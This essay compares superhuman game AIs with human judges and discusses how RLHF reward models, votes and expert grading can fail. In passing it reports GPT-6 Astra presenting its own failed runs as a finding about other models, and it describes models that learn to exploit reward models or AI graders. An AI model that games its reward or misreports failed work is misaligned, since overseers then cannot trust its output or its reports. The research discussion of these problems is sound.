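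The same rating lead can describe very different achievements. A chatbot that gets 64% of the votes against a rival, counting ties as half, leads by about 100 points, the same as AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in 2017. AlphaZero earned its lead by checkmating an opponent that was trying to stop it, while the chatbot earned its lead because visitors liked its answers. Chess scores don't depend on whether the audience understands the game, but a chatbot gains rating points if voters prefer its friendly answer with the wrong drug dose to a rival's blunt answer with the right one.

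Votes still carry information about quality. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try both versions before voting, and people are the right judges of which joke they find funnier. But the rating also counts votes from people who couldn't tell which answer was correct, and collecting more votes measures voters' preferences more precisely without separating the two groups.

Developers can also tune a chatbot specifically to win users' votes. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for conversation reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, while the public version ranked far lower. Tuning a chatbot for votes may only make it more likeable, unlike tuning a chess program to win more games against strong opponents, which would make it better at chess.

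### From votes to expert grades

Expert graders are harder to fool than casual voters. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) collects tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Experienced people from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a similar comparison for freelance projects. Evaluators decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%.

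Like a match, these tests set a model against a person on the same task. But a grader decides who won, and the person is a competent professional, not necessarily the best in the field. Winning every comparison would show that graders consistently prefer the model's work to ordinary professional work, which is a lower standard than AlphaGo met against Ke. Someone also has to choose which tasks represent the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where the most advanced models are likely to matter most.

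The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Each model got about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt. Graders checked the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard for an employee.

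The grading seems trustworthy at this level because the graders could explain the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. However, the failure to meet the standard applies only to the tasks that remained in the study. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

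A list of requirements like this can't show that a model is better than the staff. Work that meets Epoch's standard for an employee scores 100%, and work that far exceeds it would get the same score. Graders could add harder requirements, but only ones they could think of and check.

### Who could grade a better model?

People can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced. An engineer may see that a colleague's design carries the same load with half the steel, even if she couldn't have invented it herself. Experts can therefore certify that a model does better work than they do, as long as they can follow what makes it better. They can't do this reliably when the work depends on something they don't understand, because they may be unable to tell a brilliant choice from a mistake. Adding graders helps correct individual slips, but not errors that the whole profession shares.

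Another AI model could do the grading, but then someone has to show that the grader is reliable. It might rate work that resembles its own above better work by a person. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the field closely, gives the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

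Chess shows how a machine can be a good judge. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used Stockfish to pick positions with a single best move and to supply the answers. Five people, including one with a rating of 2400, each tried a sample of about 20 puzzles, and the best two got 75% right. The test can therefore grade a model that is better than all five of them, using an answer key that none of them could have written alone. The key is credible because Stockfish has a long record of winning games, not because experts approved its answers. No AI judge of legal briefs or research plans has a comparable record, and checking its grades against experts' opinions would test it only up to the level of the experts' own judgment.

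## Moves that experts misjudged

Professionals who watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in March 2016 thought many of its moves were wrong. Some of those moves turned out to be good, others gave up points without endangering the win, and a few in the fourth game were bad. Only the good moves that experts rejected are evidence that experts can't judge a superhuman player.

### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone in a fairly open area on the right-hand side, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones and on the side facing the centre. Go players call this a *shoulder hit*. It pushes the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory there and the attacker gets influence over the centre. Players usually play a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth, so by the usual reckoning AlphaGo was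 offering him too much territory.

One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, said it was not a human move but came to find it beautiful. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and eventually lost the game. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, wrote the same day that several of AlphaGo's suspected errors had turned out to help it. Lee later said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. A program trained on the commentators' first reactions would have learned to avoid the move.

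DeepMind put the chance of a person playing the move at 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this number came from the network DeepMind had trained to imitate strong players on an online server. It estimates how often such players would choose that move in that position, not how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

The number is also less remarkable than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were empty. If the network gave 99% of its probability to ten natural moves, the rest would average about 1 in 30,000 each, and most of them would be terrible. A low probability means that strong players rarely choose a move, whether it is good or bad.

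The same network suggested moves to AlphaGo's search, so the search initially gave this move low priority. But the bonus for an unlikely move grows as the search simulates other moves, so a long search can still reach it. AlphaGo then evaluated the move based on its predictions of who would win.

### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often begin a game of Go by taking a 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then invade the corner at the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets a small, safe territory there, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to warn against invading early, because a wall is most useful when the rest of the board is empty. AlphaGo's successors invaded early anyway, and professionals adopted the idea.

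The invasion is a better example of expert error than move 37 because it comes up in thousands of games, so players and programs can try it repeatedly and compare its results with those of the alternatives.

It was also part of a wider change in how professionals play the corners. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines corner patterns, the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board, in about 52,500 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Previously popular patterns quickly became less common after a strong program became publicly available in February 2017. The most common new pattern had almost never appeared before then, and its share rose to 18.7%. The combined share of the four most popular patterns rose to 37% of the total, after years between 8% and 13%.

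In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found only a modest, short-lived disruption in the first two moves across 118,000 games from four centuries. The two results are compatible if programs changed how professionals continue in a corner more than where they start.

### A queen for a knight and a bishop

Chess players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop at six together. Giving up the queen for those two pieces normally makes sense only if it wins something back within a few moves. AlphaZero sometimes made such sacrifices for an advantage that would take much longer to appear.

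*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero's line brings the bishop to the same square, but first uses it to provoke Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king. This seemingly minor pawn move weakens the king's shelter enough that White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses if Black hasn't advanced the pawn.

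The grandmaster missed the plan that led to the sacrifice, rather than rejecting the sacrifice itself. Schut and colleagues say that chess players already knew each element of the plan from other settings, but that the combination was new. The early 3-3 invasion contradicted expert advice more directly.

### Winning by half a point

Observers also criticised AlphaGo for slack moves, which give up points that a better move would have kept. Human players count points as they go, so they notice these losses. But AlphaGo's training gave the same reward for every win, whatever the margin.

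Suppose a player who is slightly ahead has to choose between these two moves:

| | Safe move | Risky move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 98% | 80% |
| Margin after a win | 0.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Margin after a loss | 0.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Average margin | +0.48 | +14.3 |
| Average win signal | +0.96 | +0.60 |

The average margin for the risky move is 0.8 × 20.5 − 0.2 × 10.5, or 14.3 points. A player who wants the largest average margin would choose it, but would lose 18 more games in every hundred than a player who chooses the safe move. A commentator who calls the safe move slack may be right about how many points it gives up, but in Go a big win counts no more than a small one.

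This is also why AlphaGo Master's half-point win over Ke Jie in 2017 doesn't show that Ke came close to beating it. The Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that people at the time still thought Ke had a chance, but that he had none.

A single point can change a player's chance of winning by 16 percentage points at the start of a Go game, but by almost nothing once one side is far ahead. The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale reports in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that a program estimates White's chance of winning from an empty board at 60% with 7.5 extra points for moving second, but 44% with 6.5.

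*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested learning from the margin instead. The researchers modified an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero to predict the final score difference and trained it on 1.4 million self-play games on a 9-by-9 board. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper. It had a clear advantage several times, but in balanced positions it sometimes overreached for a bigger win and lost. It was also much weaker than a 9-by-9 program trained on wins.

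This was a single training run that stopped improving early, so it doesn't prove that training on margin must fail. KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, plays mainly to win but also gives some weight to the score.

Slack moves are risky if the program has misjudged the position, because a later mistake that a ten-point lead could absorb would erase a half-point lead.

### Move 78

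AlphaGo had already won the match before the fourth game. It was in a strong position for the first half of that game, with a lot of influence in the centre. On move 78, Lee put a white stone between two black ones in the centre. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that commentators considered the move brilliant, and that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after the reply. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87, and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

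The reply was a real mistake, not a slack move that only looked bad to people counting points, because it reduced AlphaGo's chance of winning, which AlphaGo was trained to maximise. Commentators also criticised its play after the collapse, which the win signal may have made worse. A program trained only to win gains nothing by losing narrowly, so when its estimated chance of winning is low, it may try threats that work only if the opponent misses an obvious answer, which Lee was unlikely to do.

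Google also put the chance of a person playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. A person did play it, so such a low estimate doesn't show that a move is beyond human ability.

Move 78 may also have been weaker than its reputation suggests. In June 2016, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said that a repaired version of the program would answer it correctly and keep Black's advantage. If so, the move won because AlphaGo replied badly, and the commentators who called it brilliant were partly judging it by the result.

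### What would show that a move was good?

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls move 37 decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But both players chose those later moves with the stone already on the board. If AlphaGo had played elsewhere, the fighting would have developed differently, and some other stone might have looked just as well placed.

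AlphaGo's win is also weak evidence that move 37 was good. Suppose AlphaGo would win 80% of the time if the move was good and 70% of the time if it was a mistake. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the game ended should, after seeing AlphaGo win, put the chance that the move was good at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. AlphaGo was strong enough to win after many mistakes, and it won three other games in the match without this move.

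A better test is to replay the position many times, with strong and equally matched players on both sides, and compare move 37 with the best alternative. If the move won 60% of 1,000 games and the alternative won 55% of another 1,000, the gap would be more than twice its typical random error. With 100 games each, the same gap could easily be luck.

Deeper search is usually a more practical way to check a move. In noughts and crosses, a search can follow every continuation to the end and determine whether the move was good. In Go, it has to stop early and rely on the program's value estimates, which may share the error that produced the move. AlphaGo's own search, for example, selected its mistaken reply to move 78. A stronger program with different training is a more useful check.

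Professionals may adopt or abandon a move because of someone's reputation, so adoption isn't always independent evidence that the move is good. Beheim describes an opening move that was popular and had a respectable record of wins when Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, criticised it in 1996. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. Since 2017, professionals have also relied on programs to judge moves, so their agreement with a program isn't independent evidence either. Adoption is stronger evidence when a move keeps winning for years against opponents who are trying to refute it.

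By these standards, the case for the early 3-3 invasion is strong. The case for move 37 rests mainly on the fact that a very strong player chose it after a long search. That makes it reasonable to presume the move was good, but accounts of the game usually imply stronger evidence.

### Whether professionals caught up

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) recounts that Ke Jie, after losing to AlphaGo in 2017, said computers had shown human players to be "completely wrong". This was an exaggeration, because players had been moving towards the choices such programs make long before they could copy one. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of three centuries of human games in which players chose the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero more and more often,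 with a steep rise after 2017.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professional Go play changed after AlphaGo. They used KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. Each move scored 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's preferred move. If KataGo gave its own choice a 55% chance of winning and the professional's choice 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

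Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also found that players were departing from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. In each game, they labeled as novel the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Novel moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09, so novel moves were still no better on average. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

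Shin and colleagues tested whether the improvement came only from players memorising the program's moves. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a new position, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

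Tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests rest on a mistaken view of how Go players memorise. In chess, the whole position usually matters, so a new position can take a player beyond what they have memorised. In the early part of a Go game, the corners have little effect on one another, and players memorise patterns for each corner separately. The critic cites a practice game that left the database on move 7, although by move 36 both players had still made only moves from memorised local patterns. Early positions also tend to have many good moves of almost equal value, so a player who avoids KataGo's first choice may still be playing something familiar.

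The critic also points out that a Go game usually lasts about 240 moves, and that an earlier study by members of the same team found no improvement after move 60. On this reading, professionals learned to copy better openings but didn't become better at the decisions that usually settle the game.

The objection seriously weakens the case against memorisation, but it doesn't show that professionals learned nothing else. As the critic notes, mistakes barely lower a player's chance of winning once one side is far ahead. The quality score is therefore less sensitive late in many games, and a real improvement there might not show up in the score.

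The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study with better evidence that access to programs caused the early improvement. Korean players who had no access to a modern Go program while serving in the army didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The study still doesn't show whether players improved through understanding or memorisation.

A match in July 2026 showed how useful memorisation can be. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. In the second game he used a long corner sequence that fills a lot of space early, leaving the opponent less room to catch up. Morse told Lantz that this sequence is so complicated that professionals still make errors in it, but that Shin Jinseo played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers from studying KataGo. In Morse's view, Shin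 Jinseo calculated at least as well as the program throughout the match, and KataGo's advantage was in judging which resulting positions were better. The conditions favoured Shin Jinseo, since KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Even so, other professionals with the same handicap usually lose about nine games in ten to FineArt, another strong program.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

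Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether experts could learn ideas from a superhuman player. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero's search chose with those it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two, treating each pattern as a possible chess concept. They kept the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero hadn't yet learned but could learn from examples, then narrowed these to the ones that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

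Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in three stages.

1. They tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four of the concepts.
2. They studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words.
3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
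| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's moves, so their improvement was in predicting how AlphaZero would play. AlphaZero's match record is the reason to believe that this also made them better at chess, but the experiment didn't test whether they won more games afterwards.

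The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may partly have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. They consider this less likely with players this strong, who look for unusual ideas anyway. The new positions may also have been easier than the old ones, although the researchers divided them at random.

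The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (the typical size of the random error in that average) of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, treating each concept as one observation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is much less certain than the reported figure implies.

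The study therefore provides modest evidence that top experts can learn to find moves they would have missed. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another version of AlphaZero.

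## What a player trained on human approval would learn

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, imagined DeepMind training AlphaGo the way companies train chatbots. In his example, which The Decoder reports, people would compare pairs of Go positions and say which they preferred. About 100,000 comparisons would be used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning would then train AlphaGo to choose moves that led to high-scoring positions. Karpathy calls the reward model for chatbots "just a vibe check" in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

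Karpathy expected a version of AlphaGo trained on human approval to fail for two reasons. One is that how much people like a position is a poor measure of how likely it is to lead to a win, as the reactions to move 37 suggest.

The other reason, which Karpathy considered much worse, is that a reward model is a large network trained on a tiny sample of possible positions. It will accidentally give very high scores to some bad positions unlike any in its training data, and reinforcement learning will find them. Karpathy's example from chatbots is a model that starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the" because the reward model gives that answer a high score. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but training then finds other flaws. Karpathy concluded that RLHF has to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

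The two problems need different remedies. World champions would judge better than amateurs, but 100,000 of their comparisons would still leave almost all positions uncovered. Ten million comparisons by amateurs would cover more positions, but a player trained on them would reproduce the amateurs' mistakes more faithfully.

Part of Karpathy's 2024 description of language models is now out of date. Karpathy wrote then that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. By December 2025, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy was calling training on verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of that year. Training can now reward one of Karpathy's hard cases, rewriting Java code in Python, at least for behaving like the original code, which a test suite can check. Jokes and summaries still have no such check, and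 RLHF remains in use.

### A judge who undervalues one kind of move

A toy game shows how both problems develop during training. Suppose each game turns on one decision, which is equally likely to be either of these:

| Decision | Better move | Worse move | Raters who prefer the better move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threatened group | Save it (wins 60%) | Play elsewhere (wins 40%) | 88% |
| Open side of the board | Shoulder hit (wins 60%) | Quiet move (wins 50%) | 38% |

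The raters are usually right about threatened groups but usually wrong about shoulder hits. If the reward model predicts their votes perfectly, then by the formula for reward models, it scores saving the group 2 higher than playing elsewhere, and the quiet move 0.5 higher than the shoulder hit.

The untrained policy chooses each of the two moves half the time. Training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring move by e^(s × lead), where lead is the difference between the two moves' scores and s is the strength of the training. This is the exact solution for RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and a weaker penalty means a larger s.

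| s | Saves the group | Plays the quiet move | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 55.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 56.2% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 88% | 55.6% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% | 55.0% |

Light training helps because the raters agree strongly about threatened groups, so the policy learns about those first. Further training can improve little there and mostly removes the remaining shoulder hits. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. A player trained on wins would learn both of the better moves and win 60% of its games.

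At s = 1 the policy chooses each move exactly as often as the raters vote for it, so if the raters played as they voted, they would also win 55.7%. The player at s = 2 is therefore slightly better than the raters. The player at s = 10 is slightly worse, because it almost always makes a mistake that 62% of the raters make.

So far we have assumed a perfect reward model. Suppose instead that all the sensible moves in a position score the same, and that once in 10,000 tries the untrained policy makes the pointless move of filling in its own territory. The raters have probably never compared that move with anything. If the reward model happens to score it 5 higher than the rest, the policy plays it 1.5% of the time at s = 1, 69% at s = 2 and almost always at s = 4. The amount of training that worked best with a perfect reward model therefore leads to very bad play in this position.

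### People as opponents instead of judges

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a variant in which people take part in the training without judging anything. AlphaZero would train only against people hired online, from complete beginners to experts, instead of against itself. Everything else would stay the same, so its reward would still depend only on who wins.

Human opponents would affect what the program learns, since they choose the moves it has to answer. But training wouldn't reward it for imitating them or for playing in a way they liked. It would learn whatever beat them, including strange tactics that none of them would have thought of.

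If the hired players wanted to teach the program a cautious style, as raters they could vote for the more cautious of two moves, but as opponents they could only start losing on purpose whenever it played cautiously. Byrnes gives three reasons why this might not work. If the program is already certain to win, losing on purpose changes nothing. If a move is only fairly cautious, the opponent should play slightly worse in reply, and how much worse is hard to judge. And a style develops over a whole game, so it isn't clear when the opponent should start to lose.

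A win signal keeps people's opinions out of the reward even when the player trains against human opponents. It doesn't guarantee good play in general, because a trap that works on those opponents earns the same reward as a sound move. Training this way would also be very slow, because people can't play millions of games in a few days.

A sales chatbot rewarded for completed purchases would be more like Byrnes's player than like a chatbot trained on ratings. Customers' decisions would determine its reward, but their opinion of the conversation would matter only if it affected whether they bought.

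### Learning chess and backgammon from experts

A real chess experiment comes close to the first half of Karpathy's thought experiment. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz used the symbols that strong players add to published games, from "??" for a very poor move to "!!" for a very good one. Two alternative moves in the same position give a comparison if their symbols differ. They extracted about 190,000 usable comparisons, nearly twice Karpathy's number, and many of the annotators were grandmasters.

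They used these comparisons to set the weights in the formula that Cuckoo, an existing chess program, uses to judge positions. The formula has 16 parts, including material and king safety. More comparisons produced stronger play, and the learned versions were clearly better than a version with random weights, which was rated 2,332. But they stayed well below the original Cuckoo, which was rated 2,966.

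The learned weights predicted 65% of the annotators' preferences and the original weights 66%. Two ways of judging positions can therefore agree with experts almost equally often and still differ greatly in playing strength. The agreement rate counts every comparison equally, but the result of a game may depend on a few positions.

*Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014) added about 5 million comparisons between positions, but the extra data soon stopped helping, and the program still undervalued material. The paper found a likely cause in the fact that annotators comment on interesting positions and don't note that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is in trouble. Adding artificial positions with a decisive advantage for one side improved the results. The annotators knew what a queen is worth, but leaving it out of their comments misled the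 program much as a false belief would have.

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro (1988) trained a backgammon network on an expert's judgments of which of two moves was better. His later program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then built its successor, TD-Gammon, which learned from the results of games against itself.

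Tesauro (1995) compares the two programs in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. Neurogammon used hand-made features that described important expert concepts. TD-Gammon reached about the same strength without them, after 200,000 games. Once Tesauro gave it the same features, it became much stronger than Neurogammon. A later version, which also searched ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Robertie thought some of its new strategies were better than the way top players usually played.

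Tesauro also notes that backgammon experts had come to reject many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. A network trained on the earlier experts would have learned those beliefs. But neither this comparison nor DeepMind's comparison of human games with self-play isolates the effect of expert error, because self-play also supplied a different and practically unlimited set of games.

### Human approval in video games

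None of these programs were trained by reinforcement learning against a model of human approval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to seven Atari video games. The program never saw the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its play and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the program trained against it, and the contractors compared new clips throughout training. Each game took about 5,500 comparisons.

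The researchers then measured the player's real score. They compared it with the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on that score, and of training on the choices of an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with more points.

- On most of the games, human judges did about as well as the artificial judge or slightly worse.
- On *Q\*bert*, the program trained by people never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The artificial judge's program eventually came close to ordinary training.
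- On *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, even the artificial judge's program never matched ordinary training, so human error can't be the only reason for a shortfall.
- On *Enduro*, a racing game, human approval beat training on the real score.

In *Enduro*, a program that tries actions at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Their approval worked better than the score because it came earlier and served the same goal. AlphaZero needed such help less because in self-play one side wins every game that isn't drawn, even when both play terribly.

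These results are encouraging for training on human approval, though each game had only one run with human judges. Atari also suits human judges well, because a two-second clip can show whether one car has overtaken another. A two-second clip of Go would show at most one stone being played, and the effect of that move may not be clear for another hundred moves.

In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, the program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. This test used the artificial judge, whose preferences matched the score exactly, so the failure came from the reward model, which had learned only part of those preferences. This is Karpathy's second problem without the first.

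### Training too hard against a reward model

*Over-optimisation* means raising a reward so far that the real objective gets worse. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model to score highly on each one.

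The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them.

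The true score peaks where the slope of this curve, α − β log d − β, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Lowering β to 0.4 in this example raises the peak to about 1.8 and moves it out to d = 4.5.

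Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that more comparisons helped above that number. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because training leads to kinds of answers for which the reward model's rules of thumb no longer work. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model will favour length even once answers have become too long. Random errors in the reward model don't easily explain the fall, because pushing the reward higher would then still bring some true improvement, though less than expected.

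Fresh comparisons should help, as they did in *Pong*. If developers divide the same total movement d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula gives k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), which simplifies to d(α − β log d + β log k). In the example above, four rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

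Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth and found that the same formula fitted the results.

We can't tell from these experiments how much training Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons could support before the play got worse. The experiments are about text, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without identifying an explicit law for its effect. The gold model was also right by definition, so the experiment left out any difference between what raters choose and what they really want. A Go player trained on approval would face that difference as well as the limits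 of learning from a fixed number of comparisons.

### Judging is easier than playing

Karpathy's favourite explanation of why RLHF helps chatbots despite its faults is that judging is often easier than doing. Someone who would struggle to write a poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, but can easily see whether it lands upright.

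Training on human approval can therefore produce a player that is better than its judges. In Go, how much better depends partly on how well averaging removes people's mistakes.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of games from the chess server Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. None of them received the rules or a picture of the board. When the researchers made the models choose their most likely move almost every time, the first two played at a level of about 1500. That put the first model 500 points above the strongest players it learned from, a lead that gives an expected score of about 95% against them.

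Suppose 40% of weak players find the one good move in a position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six blunders. A model that copies these players in proportion blunders 60% of the time. A model that always picks the most common move, in effect taking a vote among the players, never blunders in this position. But if 60% of the players make the same blunder, this second model makes it every time.

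The third model didn't rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data were less varied, and suggest that stronger players' mistakes are less scattered and so cancel out less well. They also say their results aren't evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert couldn't.

These models imitated moves rather than learning from approval, but a reward model averages its raters' judgments in a similar way. If 25 raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better of two moves, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right 31% of the time. Averaging therefore helps when most raters tend to pick the better move, but makes errors more likely when most tend to pick the worse one.

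A model can also outperform the model that labels its training data by drawing on what it already knows. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) had a small language model label chess puzzles, often incorrectly, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured how much this closed the gap between the small model's accuracy and the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. For example, if the small model solves 30% of puzzles, and the large one solves 70% after training on correct answers but 46% after training on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered 16 of the 40 points, or 40% of the gap.

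In the real experiment, the large model recovered more than 40% of the gap in some cases where the two models were close in size. With the smallest teachers, it recovered almost nothing. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share, which is a bad sign for training models that are far more capable than their judges. Adding two models of intermediate size between teacher and student, each teaching the next, improved the chess results.

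It didn't help when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model in RLHF. The larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task. Burns and colleagues also warn that their large models had already read a great deal of human work at the level being tested. The weak labels may have brought out chess knowledge that the models had picked up from people, and people can't supply that knowledge for moves that no one understands. A follow-up, *Trust Functions* (2026), trains the stronger model to learn when to trust the weaker model that supplies its labels. This method too needs an answer key to tell whether the stronger model has improved on the weaker one in chess.

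Search can improve further on human judgment. The Stockfish that AlphaZero first played was stronger than the people who had designed its formula, because it applied the formula to positions many moves ahead. But Stockfish also relied on more than human judgment, since its search recognised checkmate by the rules and its developers tested changes to the program by playing games. Go programs had no comparably good formula to search with.

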